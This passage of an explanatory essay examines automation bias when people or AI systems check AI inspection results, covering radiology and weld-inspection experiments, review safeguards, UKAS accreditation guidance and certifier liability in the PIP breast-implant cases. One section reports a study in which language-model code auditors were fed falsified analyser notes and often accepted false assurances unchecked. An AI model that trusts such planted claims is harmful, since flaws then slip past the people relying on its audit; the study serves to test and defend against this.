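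Smaller studies are also encouraging. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI support were more accurate and spent more of their time on suspicious areas. The test involved 12 radiologists and 150 women, half of them with cancer, according to Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes*, which also reports no evidence of a change in average sensitivity, specificity or reading time. The radiologists therefore seem to have improved at grading suspicion, which may not have changed many decisions to recall women. According to Pesapane, a study that appeared a week after the eye-tracking results found that AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

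Software can bring these benefits and still cause the harm seen in the experiments. Similarly, the students in the flight simulation did better overall with software, even though its failures misled them. *The message matters* describes this pattern in earlier research, where correct prompts reduced misses and faulty ones increased them. The overall result therefore depends mainly on how often the software fails.

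This also helps explain why older software disappointed. American clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection, but Pesapane recounts that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. The old program put about two marks on every case, most of them on healthy tissue. Current systems are much more accurate, and the Swedish programme also used AI to decide how many people should read each mammogram, so we can't tell from its results how much of the benefit came from the marks.

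The 2004 experiment is too old to show how often current software fails, but its finding about readers still seems to hold. More than twenty years later, experienced readers using a current product again missed many more of the cancers that the software had missed. The drop was larger in the later experiment, but the two experiments used different cases and designs, so the difference doesn't show that the problem has grown.

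These rates are hard to apply to daily work because half to two thirds of the cases in the test sets were cancers, and disease is far rarer in practice. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe, a professor at Harvard Medical School, who says that about 0.4% of North American women at screening have cancer and that people miss more as disease becomes rarer. Readers at work therefore probably overlook a larger share of cancers than these tests suggest, with or without AI. Prescreening partly offsets this by removing healthy cases. In Wolfe's example, removing half of them would double the rate of cancer in the rest to 0.8%. The prescreening in EPRI's reactor trial left only 2% of the data, so any flaws the software had kept would have been about 50 times as common in what the analyst saw. That may well help people recognise the cracks that the software flagged, but it doesn't help them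 find any that it removed.

Plant operators could adapt the Swedish method of counting missed cancers. When an inspection finds a crack, they could re-examine the stored scan from the previous inspection, as investigators did with the steam generator weld whose cracks inspectors had missed in 2009. If the crack was already visible, they could check the software's log to see whether it had marked the signal, and the inspector's report to see how the inspector had interpreted it. One plant would collect few such cases, but by pooling them the industry could eventually estimate how often inspectors catch the software's real errors in ordinary work.

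## What a human check adds and which safeguards help

With estimates of how often reviewers catch the software's misses and how often they dismiss its correct flags, an inspection body could calculate what their check adds. A flaw gets through if the software misses it and the reviewer overlooks it too, or if the software flags it and the reviewer wrongly clears it:

share of flaws missed = (share the AI misses × share of those the reviewer also overlooks) + (share the AI flags × share of those the reviewer dismisses)

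In an invented example, the AI alone would miss 5 of 100 real weld flaws and a person alone would miss 20. If the person reads every scan without seeing the AI's marks, the person's errors are independent of the AI's, and either can reject a weld, then the person would overlook 20% of the AI's 5 misses and only one flaw would get through.

A reviewer who sees the AI's marks first will probably do worse. If they overlook 80% of the flaws the AI missed, four get through. If they can also clear flagged signals and wrongly dismiss 3% of the 95 correct flags, almost three more get through. That makes about seven missed flaws, compared with five for the AI alone.

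| Arrangement | AI misses that stay missed | Correct flags dismissed | Flaws missed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | – | 20 |
| AI alone | 5 | – | 5 |
| Independent second reading, either can reject | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reviewer overlooks 80% of the AI's misses | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Same reviewer, also dismisses 3% of correct flags | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Prescreening, reviewer dismisses 3% of correct flags | 5 | 3 | 8 |

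Hiding the AI's marks from a second reader isn't enough to make the two readings independent, because some flaws are hard for both people and AI to detect. In the 2004 mammography experiment, readers who never saw the program's marks failed to recall only 10% of the women whose cancers the program had marked correctly, but 54% of those whose cancers it had left unmarked. At that rate, a second reader would on average miss 2.7 of the 5 flaws the AI missed, instead of one.

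The formula also gives a break-even point. The reviewer who overlooks 80% of the AI's misses catches one extra flaw in 100, so the check increases the total number of missed flaws if they dismiss more than about 1% of the AI's correct flags. If the AI missed just one flaw in 100, the same reviewer would catch only 0.2 extra flaws per 100, and the limit would fall to one correct flag in 500. Better software therefore makes it harder for a human check to reduce the number of missed flaws.

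Experiments have given mixed results on whether adding a human check improves detection. Bertović's trainees left fewer flaws out of the report than the software did, whereas the Swiss factory workers who saw only an AI score found fewer defective boards than the AI did alone. An inspection body could avoid most wrong dismissals by letting a reviewer add flaws freely but keeping each flagged signal in the report until a second qualified person also clears it.

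### Clearing false alarms

False alarms matter too, and reviewers are often most useful for clearing them. In PNNL's tests, 44% of the software's indications were real. At that rate, the 95 correct flags in the example come with about 121 false ones. A reviewer who clears 90% of the false flags spares the client 109 unnecessary rejections but adds slightly under two missed flaws. That is worthwhile if missing a flaw does less than about 60 times as much harm as rejecting a sound weld, which may well be true for a garden gate but is very unlikely for a reactor vessel.

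However, almost no nuclear plant could use the software without a person to clear its false alarms. EPRI's model flagged about 2% of the data from a reactor head, and a plant that treated every flag as a defect would spend weeks repairing sound metal. A reviewer who is unsure can also order another scan from a different angle, which costs less than a repair and is safer than clearing the signal.

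How well people resist false alarms seems to depend on experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans where the AI raised a false alarm as unremarkable when they read them without AI, but only 23% when they read them with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the differences between groups are imprecise.

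### What prescreening puts out of reach

A reviewer who sees only flagged data can't catch the AI's 5 misses, even with safeguards that make the reviewer more attentive. Any flags the reviewer wrongly dismisses add to those misses.

The German mammography programme shows how much might be lost by removing the human check when the model is good. Eisemann and colleagues report that the software tagged 59% of the examinations in the AI group as normal, but radiologists still read them and found 20 cancers, out of 1,679 detected in the whole group. If the software had cleared these examinations automatically, the women with those 20 cancers would have received an all-clear. The researchers calculated that the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in ordinary screening, instead of 17.6% higher, and that radiologists would have recalled 15% fewer women.

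Twenty is a minimum, since the radiologists may have overlooked other cancers in the same examinations. They spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest. Normal images are easier to read, so the difference doesn't prove that the tag made the radiologists careless. Still, a plant considering prescreening should find out how many flaws its model would screen out, which requires somebody to read data the model has set aside.

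### Reading before the AI answers

If reviewers follow the machine because they see its answer first, an obvious remedy is to make them answer before they see it. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, meaning any step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

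*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested the effect of having professionals answer before they see the AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags immediately, and eight had to record their own diagnosis before the flags appeared. When the AI flagged something, 71% of diagnoses agreed with it among those who saw the flags immediately, compared with 65% among those who answered first. On findings where radiologists seldom disagree, those who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% compared with 96%). These differences are small, and with so few participants some may be due to chance.

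Radiologists who had answered first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI. They found the AI useful on 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. Surprisingly, answering first took no longer, with both groups averaging just over three minutes per image.

Their reluctance to revise would be a problem for an employer who expects people to learn from the AI's answer. It could help an inspection body, because a first reading that the inspector doesn't change after seeing the software's result is closer to independent. But the body then needs a rule for disagreements. A flaw reported in either reading should stay in the report until a third person has looked at it, or the independent reading will have achieved little.

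The German programme's alerts also appeared only after a radiologist had judged the examination normal. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, accepted 1,077 and diagnosed 204 cancers as a result. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway, since two people read every examination. Examinations that the software classified as highly suspicious took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for those it left unclassified, but fewer than one examination in 100 led to an alert.

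Reading all of a reactor head's data before seeing the flags would cancel the time saving that plants buy the software for. For measuring cracks, however, the software could show the inspector where a crack is but hide its depth until the inspector has measured it. This would take little extra time, since the inspector should be measuring anyway, and would prevent the software's 4.6 mm from biasing the inspector's measurement.

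*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an experiment with online workers, found a larger effect but also a limit. The 199 participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw the advice with an explanation, while others used designs that, for example, made them wait for it or decide for themselves before seeing it.

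| When the advice was wrong | Followed it | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with an explanation | 64% | 8% |
| Advice with cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The drop from 64% to 48% is a small to moderate effect (d = 0.36, where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation). Forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy that people lost through wrong advice. But over all questions, people did about equally well with forcing (57%) and with explanations (56%), so a loss when the advice was correct apparently offset the gain when it was wrong. People also found the forcing designs more complex.

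Forcing designs don't always reduce bias. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three of them failed to do so among 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can become a formality, or make people hold more firmly to a mistaken first view. For example, an inspector who has written down "no flaw" may well defend that judgment.

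Online workers are also a poor substitute for inspectors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't had tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the other studies of this kind found much weaker evidence of the bias. But radiologists and airport screeners have shown large effects on realistic tasks, so testing is still necessary with experts.

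### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations help when they make checking the machine's answer easier than doing the task. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when they did this. The heat maps in the Swiss factory made checking easier in this way, because a worker only had to compare the coloured spot with the picture of a good board. This may be why workers with heat maps did better than those with only a score.

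A useful explanation of a crack depth would show the two points on the scan that the software measured between. An inspector could quickly see whether one of them lies on the wrong echo. A paragraph on why the model classified the signal as a crack would take longer to check and might sound convincing even if it were wrong. Neither explanation helps with a crack that the software didn't mark, because there is no finding to explain.

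Correcting the software's output also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took more effort. An inspection body makes it easier to agree with the software than to disagree if its inspectors can accept a depth with one click but have to fill in a form to change it.

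AI marks can shorten or lengthen reading time. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, two radiologists took about 15% longer with AI. The junior's median time rose from 107 to 122 seconds and the senior's from 89 to 103. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the median reading time fell from 6 seconds to 3, without a significant change in diagnostic accuracy. An employer can't tell from reading times alone whether a check is working.

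The veterinary radiologists responded more to the software's flag than to its confidence scores, which should in theory help reviewers judge when to be careful. The software showed a score for every finding and added a red triangle at 60% or more. Radiologists who saw this output from the start reported 48% of the findings scored from 60% to 65%, but only 20% of those scored from 55% to 59%. The scores in the two groups were close, so the triangle probably accounts for much of the difference. Among radiologists who answered before seeing the output, the figures were 40% and 25%.

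The score itself can also be wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* notes that the probability a language model assigns to its next piece of text is not the probability that its conclusion is correct. A laboratory that has tested its scores on known flaws could use the scores to decide which signals need two readers. That would probably be more useful than relying on each inspector to judge how far to trust a score of 62%.

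### Training, planted flaws and feedback

There is little evidence that training people on the machine's failures helps. Bertović's trainees accepted fewer planted errors if they had spotted one early, but those who did may simply have been more careful. An inspection body could still show its inspectors the cracks that its model missed in testing. This takes an hour or two and, unlike a general warning about automation bias, teaches them what such cracks look like. It might also make them dismiss more correct flags, so the body should measure both effects.

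Planted flaws give inspectors something to find, like the fake threat images that airports already mix into screeners' work. Virkkunen, Haapalainen and colleagues (2017) developed an equivalent for ultrasound in *Effect of Feedback and Variation on Inspection Reliability*. They scanned a stainless steel pipe weld with three artificially grown fatigue cracks, removed the cracks' signals from the data and put them back at random positions. They also changed the strength of the signals to imitate cracks of other sizes. Each test consisted of 150 images, many without flaws, and the inspector clicked on anything that looked like a crack. The software then calculated how the probability of detection rose with crack size.

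The researchers tried this on nine people during a week-long course for advanced inspectors. Half the group practised with a version that showed them their hits, misses and false calls after every image. The researchers excluded one participant, who made 1,290 false calls. Three of the four remaining people with feedback improved markedly, judged by the crack size they could find with 90% probability at 95% confidence. The fourth got better at finding small cracks but still missed some large ones.

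This is encouraging but weak evidence. People with feedback completed three or four full tests each, while three of the four without it completed only one, so practice may explain some of the improvement. No AI took part, so the experiment didn't test whether feedback helps people catch a machine's errors. Virkkunen also works for Trueflaw, which sells artificial flaws. But the underlying argument is sound, because inspectors seldom learn what they missed. After a qualification exam, they usually learn only whether they passed, so they have little chance to correct a bad habit.

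Artificial flaws have drawbacks too. Inspectors may learn to recognise the artificial signals instead of cracks, particularly if the laboratory keeps reusing a few originals. Someone also has to remove every planted flaw before a report goes to the client.

### Sampling the data that the software set aside

Reading a random sample of the unflagged data gives little protection to a single vessel. When the software is good, it is also a slow way to measure how many flaws the software misses. With a 10% sample and an inspector who recognises 80% of the flaws in it, the chance of catching any particular miss is 8%. If the software misses 5% of flaws, the chance that it misses a given flaw and the inspector then finds it is 0.05 × 0.08, or 0.4%. The plant would need to inspect material with about 750 real flaws to have a 95% chance of discovering even one miss, which could take decades.

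In the German data, reading the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal once, at 39 seconds each, takes about 1,700 hours, or 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers. A random tenth of the examinations would have contained about two cancers. A laboratory can get an answer much sooner with planted flaws, because it knows where they are and can use as many as it likes. Sampling is still worthwhile because it can catch surprises that planted flaws don't reproduce, such as a new type of steel or a worn probe. It also helps inspectors stay in practice at searching.

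### Making reviewers accountable

In another experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer omission and commission errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A similar attempt with professional pilots had no significant effect. The most natural explanation is that pilots already feel responsible for their aircraft, so being held accountable by researchers added little. If so, adding a second signature line to an inspection report will do little to reduce errors by inspectors, who already sign.

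What the employer rewards may matter more. An inspector who must explain every late report but never a missed flag is in practice accountable for speed. Planting flaws would let the employer discuss how many the inspector caught as well as which reports were late, although fear of the result can also make people work more slowly than usual, as it did with Bertović's experienced inspectors.

### A second AI as the checker

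Another AI doesn't get tired, and a laboratory could test it on thousands of scans overnight, but it isn't automatically independent. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied language models that check computer code for security flaws with the help of a static analyser, an older kind of tool that examines code without running it. This resembles a second AI reviewing an inspection report written by the first.

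The researchers used 916 pairs of real functions, each made up of a flawed version and its repaired version. They gave the models notes from the analyser but falsified some of them, either as false assurances that a flawed function contained the missing safety check or as false alarms that a repaired function still lacked it. They then compared the models' verdicts with those on the same functions when the notes were true. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four vendors.

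False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the flaws with true notes and 64% with false assurances. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 67% to 79% because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. The model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. In a replication on seven new models, six showed the same asymmetry, but a few models were barely affected by either kind of false note.

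The model failed mostly because it did not check the claims in the notes. When the researchers asked deepseek-chat to check each claim in a separate step, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. They then tested a remedy in which one call checks the notes against the code and a second call does the audit with a list of the refuted claims. This doubles the number of calls. On 300 new pairs, it raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For another model, detection rose only from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance.

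Telling the models to be careful was unreliable. An instruction to treat assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the functions used to choose that instruction. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. A laboratory that tries several prompts and keeps the best should therefore test it again on new cases. Making the model audit the code before it saw the notes helped little against false assurances.

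These percentages don't carry over to weld inspection, because they come from tests on code rather than ultrasound, and the researchers wrote the false notes themselves. But an inspection report consists largely of assurances, such as "no reportable indications in this section", and the models tended to accept such assurances without checking. A second AI should therefore read the raw scan without seeing the first one's findings.

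A second model may share the first one's blind spots if both were trained on similar specimens. Suppose each model misses 5% of flaws. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same flaw only once in 400. If the second model also missed 60% of the flaws that the first had missed, both would miss three in 100. A laboratory can estimate the actual rate by testing both models on known flaws and counting those that both miss. A model that uses different data, such as a scan from another angle, is more likely to make independent errors than a rival product that uses the same file. Neither model will detect that the technician scanned the wrong weld unless somebody has designed a check for it.

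### How a laboratory could test its own reviewers

A laboratory that wanted to validate its human review of weld scans, as Burugupalli and colleagues recommend for drug development, could proceed as follows:

1. **Build the test set.** Collect scans whose flaws have a known position and depth, along with plenty of sound metal, and add artificial flaws where real ones are scarce. The 150-image test by Virkkunen and colleagues is a workable model. If an image takes a minute, one session takes two and a half hours.
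2. **Run the software first.** Use the version that is in service and record its misses, correct flags, false flags and wrong depths. Keep adding flaws until it has missed about 30. A model that misses 5% would need some 600 flaws, but the reviewers need to see only the missed ones and a selection of the rest.
3. **Have each reviewer read the scans twice,** once with the software and once without, several weeks apart. Half should start with the software. They should also read some scans twice without it, to show how often they change their minds anyway.
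4. **Keep the working conditions normal,** including the screens, the workload and some sessions late in a shift. Where possible, mix test scans into routine work, and have someone outside the shift keep the list so that none reaches a client.
5. **Count the errors separately.** Record how many of the software's misses the reviewers overlooked, how many correct flags they dismissed, how many false alarms they cleared and how far their depths moved towards the software's.
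6. **Put the rates into the formula** with the software's real miss rate, and compare the result with the software alone and the reviewers alone. The laboratory should decide beforehand what result would make it change the procedure.
7. **Change one safeguard at a time,** then repeat the test with new scans. Repeat it also when the model changes.

With the two readings in step 3, a laboratory can separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes, as Rosbach and colleagues did with pathologists. They also note that researchers disagree about whether time pressure increases the bias, so the laboratory has good reason to test its own night shift.

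Thirty misses still give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 12 of them, the true rate could be between 25% and 58%. The laboratory can pool results from several reviewers, but they may all miss the same few cracks, so pooling improves the estimate less than the same number of independent results would. Estimating the rate of wrong dismissals takes a larger sample because the break-even point is so low. Reviewers would have to accept about 300 correct flags without dismissing any to show, with 95% confidence, that they dismiss fewer than 1%.

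The test will probably overstate how well reviewers perform, since they will see more flaws and more software errors than in ordinary work. A failure is therefore more informative than a pass. If the software and reviewers together miss more flaws than the software alone even under these conditions, the laboratory should stop letting reviewers clear a flag on their own.

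## Who answers for a wrong certificate

A laboratory that tests its software and reviewers this thoroughly will still sometimes pass a cracked weld. Several people may have contributed to the error, though blame tends to fall on one, usually the inspector whose name is on the report. It therefore helps to separate four responsibilities.

- **The tool.** The vendor answers for whether the software works as described, and for what its updates do.
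- **Approval of its use.** Somebody at the inspection body decided that the software was good enough for this type of weld, and answers for the tests behind that decision.
- **The individual decision.** The inspector who accepted the depth of 4.6 mm answers for errors that he or she could fairly have been expected to catch, and so does a reviewer who relied on the report.
- **Putting errors right.** Somebody has to find the other affected certificates, warn the people who rely on them and correct them, even if nobody was at fault.

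Since the accreditation standards require a person to make the certification decision, someone always answers for that decision. The other responsibilities can easily fall to nobody unless the certification body assigns them. Correcting the certificate is especially easy to neglect while people argue about blame, although it may be the only way left to prevent an accident.

### How a body can assign responsibility

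UKAS's June 2025 technical bulletin sets out who should do what when an accredited body uses AI. Like the later joint bulletin, it adds no requirements, but UKAS says feedback on it could lead to formal ones.

The body should assign responsibility for deciding that an AI system is fit for purpose and for authorising its use. The bulletin doesn't require this to be one named person, so a committee could do it. But a single manager would be easier to question after an accident and would probably read the test results more carefully before approving them. The body should also assign responsibility for reviewing the system's performance regularly and reporting on it to top management.

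Each system needs an impact assessment, which considers how its intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people. For crack-sizing software, an obvious misuse is an inspector accepting every depth without measuring. The impact assessment feeds into a risk assessment, which should also cover the danger of staff relying too much on the software. UKAS suggests audits, training and "a human-in-the-loop oversight mechanism" as possible remedies. A body could therefore cite human oversight as protection against staff who don't check properly, which is circular unless it has tested how well that oversight works.

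If an outside company runs the software, the inspection body should make sure that the company meets the same expectations. The inspection body stays responsible for the results, so it needs a contract that requires the company to announce updates, supply test results and keep old versions.

The body should also publish how it uses AI, how it validated the outputs and how it monitors and periodically revalidates the systems. A company buying a pressure vessel could use this information to choose between inspection bodies. The information is general, so the buyer would have to ask to find out whether software measured the crack in a particular vessel.

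### Six weeks of undersized cracks

Suppose an inspection body uses crack-sizing software that runs on the vendor's servers. One Monday the vendor installs an update, and from then on the software measures cracks about 0.6 mm too shallow. Six weeks later, an inspector rescans one of the welds for another reason and notices the difference. By then the software has read 900 welds. It reported cracks in 60 of them, and the body rejected four as deeper than the 5 mm limit and passed 56. (All these figures are invented.)

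The inspectors could hardly have noticed the problem from one weld. Their measurements are uncertain by ±0.8 mm, so a difference of 0.6 mm looks like ordinary disagreement. If they also moved 44% of the way towards the software's figure, as the pathologists did with tumour cells, the depths they recorded would be about 0.26 mm too small, and the error would be even harder to see. Blaming them would make them the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

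Someone who looked at many welds together would have had a better chance. Suppose that crack depths vary from weld to weld with a standard deviation of 1.2 mm, and that the body finds ten cracks a week. After one week, the standard error, which measures how much the average varies by chance, is 1.2/√10, or 0.38 mm. A drop of 0.6 mm in the average could easily be luck. After three weeks and 30 cracks, the standard error is 0.22 mm, and the same drop is 2.7 times as large. That is a good reason to measure some of the welds again, though it doesn't prove that the software is wrong, since the welds may have improved. UKAS asks bodies to record monitoring data so that they can detect trends, and to apply statistics where practicable.

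Whoever approved the update could have caught the error on the first day by running the new version on stored scans of cracks whose true depth the body knew. The bulletin requires authorisation, a record of the risks and validation before software changes take effect. If the vendor installed the update without telling anyone, the body had no chance to make these checks. The vendor then bears much of the responsibility, but so does the manager who signed a contract that allowed updates without notice.

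Once the body discovers the error, it should take the software out of service until the vendor has corrected it and somebody has verified that it works. The procedure in the bulletin also covers work already done:

1. Stop or repeat current work, and hold back reports where necessary.
2. Assess how serious the fault is, including its effect on earlier results.
3. Decide whether those results are still acceptable.
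4. Notify clients and recall reports where necessary.
5. Update the impact and risk assessments if the fault has shown them to be wrong.
6. Have the person assigned to do so authorise the restart.

In the example, the body would start with the passes closest to the limit. Adding 0.6 mm to each reported depth puts every crack reported above 4.4 mm over the limit. Suppose seven of the 56 passed welds are in this group. The body should warn the owners of those vessels immediately, then read the other 49 again, because the software may have been off by more than 0.6 mm on some cracks.

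The 840 welds without a reported crack need attention too. A crack that is really 1.5 mm deep would measure 0.9 mm, so the body would leave it out if it reports only cracks of at least 1 mm. The crack isn't dangerous yet, but the plant won't monitor its growth because nobody knows it exists. To find such cracks, the body has to run all 900 scans through the previous version of the software.

The bulletin mentions notifying only the client, which may not be enough. The client may be the manufacturer, who has since sold the vessel to a chemical plant, and the certification body may have relied on the inspection report to certify the vessel. A recall works only if the warning reaches the plant's operator. The inspection body could require clients to pass warnings on and ask them to confirm that they have.

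In this example, the error came to light by luck. Complaints can also reveal errors, but the manufacturer of a wrongly passed vessel has little reason to complain. It therefore helps that UKAS includes internal challenges through whistleblowing procedures, which give an inspector who finds the new depths suspiciously small a way to raise the matter. As with appeals, people who had no part in the original work make the decision. The body must also keep the complainant informed and not discriminate against anyone for complaining.

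### The records a recall needs

UKAS doesn't list the records that a body should keep for each AI reading, but the recall it describes is hardly possible without them. Requiring somebody to review every result isn't enough because, as Tan points out, that doesn't by itself record who the reviewer was, what they checked, or which specification they checked it against.

| Record | What the body does with it | What happens without it |
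|---|---|---|
| Raw scan data | Reads the welds again with a sound version | Technicians have to rescan up to 900 welds, some in vessels already in use |
| Model version | Picks out the readings by the faulty version | The body has to guess from dates |
| Settings | Repeats the original reading exactly | A different result may come from the settings and not the update |
| Software's output | Finds the passes above 4.4 mm | Only final depths remain, which inspectors may have altered |
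| Reviewer's own reading | Compares it with the software's depth | Nobody can tell whether the reviewer measured anything |
| Changes | Sees who altered a depth, when and why | A correction looks the same as an original reading |
| Approver | Asks what evidence the person relied on | Investigators have nobody to question |
| Time of each step | Matches readings to the six weeks | The search covers the wrong certificates |

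The time of the reading matters more than the date on the certificate. A search by certificate date would miss a certificate issued in the seventh week if the software read the scan in the sixth. It would also lead to the unnecessary recall of a certificate issued in the first week if the reading was made before the update. Even reading times are a poor substitute for the model version if the vendor updated its servers on different days.

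The reviewer's own reading is most useful if the reviewer made it before seeing the software's depth. Suppose that for one of the seven urgent welds the file shows 5.3 mm from the reviewer, 4.6 mm from the software and a final depth of 4.6 mm. The body then has independent evidence that the crack was too deep, and a reason to ask why the reviewer accepted the software's figure. If the file contains only the final depth, the body cannot tell whether the two readings differed.

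A body also needs to link each report to a serial number, a certificate and the vessel's present owner. Otherwise it may know which readings were wrong but not where the vessels are. It needs access to the old model too. If the vendor has deleted that model, the body can have inspectors read the scans by hand or use another program, but it can't reproduce what the software would have reported before the update.

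### The PIP breast implants

If somebody is hurt before the recall is complete, a court may have to decide whether the certifier must pay. European courts have dealt with this question at length in a case that did not involve AI. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. The German group TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system and the design of its implants. It did so as a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state designates to assess products under EU law. From late 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheap gel that was not in the approved design. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation the same month, and women sought compensation from the certifier.

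Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received her implants in Germany, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company wasn't using the approved gel. According to the German court, TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected business records or had the implants tested. Two German courts rejected her claim. The second held that certification wasn't meant to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough as long as TÜV had no reason to suspect anything.

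Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret the medical devices directive in force at the time. The *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or go through business records. But it has "a duty to be alert", so if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

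The Court of Justice also disagreed with the German appeal court about the purpose of certification. It held that a notified body's involvement is meant to protect the device's end users, but left it to national law to determine when they can claim damages. Notified bodies had to carry liability insurance, but this requirement alone didn't entitle patients to compensation.

### What the French courts decided

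French courts had faced the same question since 2013, when the commercial court in Toulon held both the notified body and a French company in the same group liable, according to a statement from the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the reversal in 2018. According to Assemblée nationale records, it objected that the appeal court hadn't asked whether PIP's accounts would have shown a mismatch between the gel PIP bought and the implants it sold.

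In February 2021, the appeal court in Aix reached the opposite conclusion from its earlier one in two further cases. Its press release, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021), explains that it admitted claims from 13,456 women and upheld a provisional payment of €3,000 each for anxiety, or about €40 million in total. It turned away another 6,205 women because their documents didn't establish that they had received the implant TÜV had certified. Who could claim therefore depended on records linking a certificate to an individual item, and so did whom a manufacturer could have warned.

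The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) upheld the finding that TÜV was at fault. In 2004, PIP bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. It had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its purchasing database but hadn't falsified the records for the approved gel. TÜV's auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit, and they had checked the purchasing department. The court accepted that the mismatch between purchases and production was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming.

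TÜV argued that professional standards called for periodic audits and samples, and that nobody had to compare purchases with production unless there was already a sign of trouble. The comparison was also difficult, because PIP bought many materials, made several kinds of implant and could have used old stock. These are fair objections to a duty to reconcile every manufacturer's accounts. They are weaker for a year in which PIP bought no approved gel, and the court treated that gap as the sign of trouble.

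The French company had taken part in the audits as a subcontractor. The Cour de cassation upheld its liability too, because the company itself had not been vigilant when it checked the purchasing department.

But the court overturned other parts of the 2021 judgment. The Aix court had held the companies responsible for implants certified from April 2001 onwards, although the fraud started in late 2002 and the companies should have noticed the mismatch at an audit in November 2004. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory and sent the question to the Lyon appeal court. The Paris appeal court had chosen a different period, September 2006 to April 2010, and Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that the Cour de cassation rejected that limit too. The Cour de cassation also overturned the Versailles appeal court's dismissal of more than 200 women's claims.

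Later decisions followed the same line. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two 2024 rulings on a certifier's liability for failing to make inspections that could have revealed the defect. In January 2026, nearly 16 years after the inspectors discovered the gel, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay final damages to 371 women (Swissinfo, *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*). The women's lawyer put the amounts at between €6,000 and €47,000 each and expected more decisions over the next two years.

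### What the PIP rulings suggest for AI

The rulings apply to AI only by analogy. They concern medical devices, French rules on fault and a manufacturer that deceived its certifier, whereas nobody in the faulty update example intended to deceive anyone. But a court could similarly ask what the inspection body should have noticed in the information it already had.

In the six-week example, the software's log showed recorded crack depths falling immediately after an update. An inspection body that had this log but never checked the trend would be uncomfortably close to TÜV's position. Keeping fewer logs wouldn't reliably protect it, because a claimant could cite UKAS's advice on monitoring and argue that a careful body would have kept more.

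The dispute over dates would also affect liability. If the body's fault was failing to validate the update, it would be responsible from the first day. If the vendor had concealed the update and the body's only fault was failing to notice the trend, the body's responsibility might start in the third week, when the drop became hard to explain by chance. A worker injured by a vessel that the body passed in the first week might then have a claim only against the vendor, or against the body for failing to recall the report later.

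The women sued companies, not the auditors who had visited the factory. Their case shows that a court can examine how a certifier organised its work without singling out whoever signed, though it doesn't prove that an individual inspector can never be liable. The ruling on the French subcontractor is also relevant to vendors, because a company that reads scans for an inspection body does part of the inspection, much as the subcontractor did part of the audits. A vendor that only sells a program is harder to compare with the subcontractor, and product liability law is the more natural basis for a claim against it.

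### Product liability for AI software

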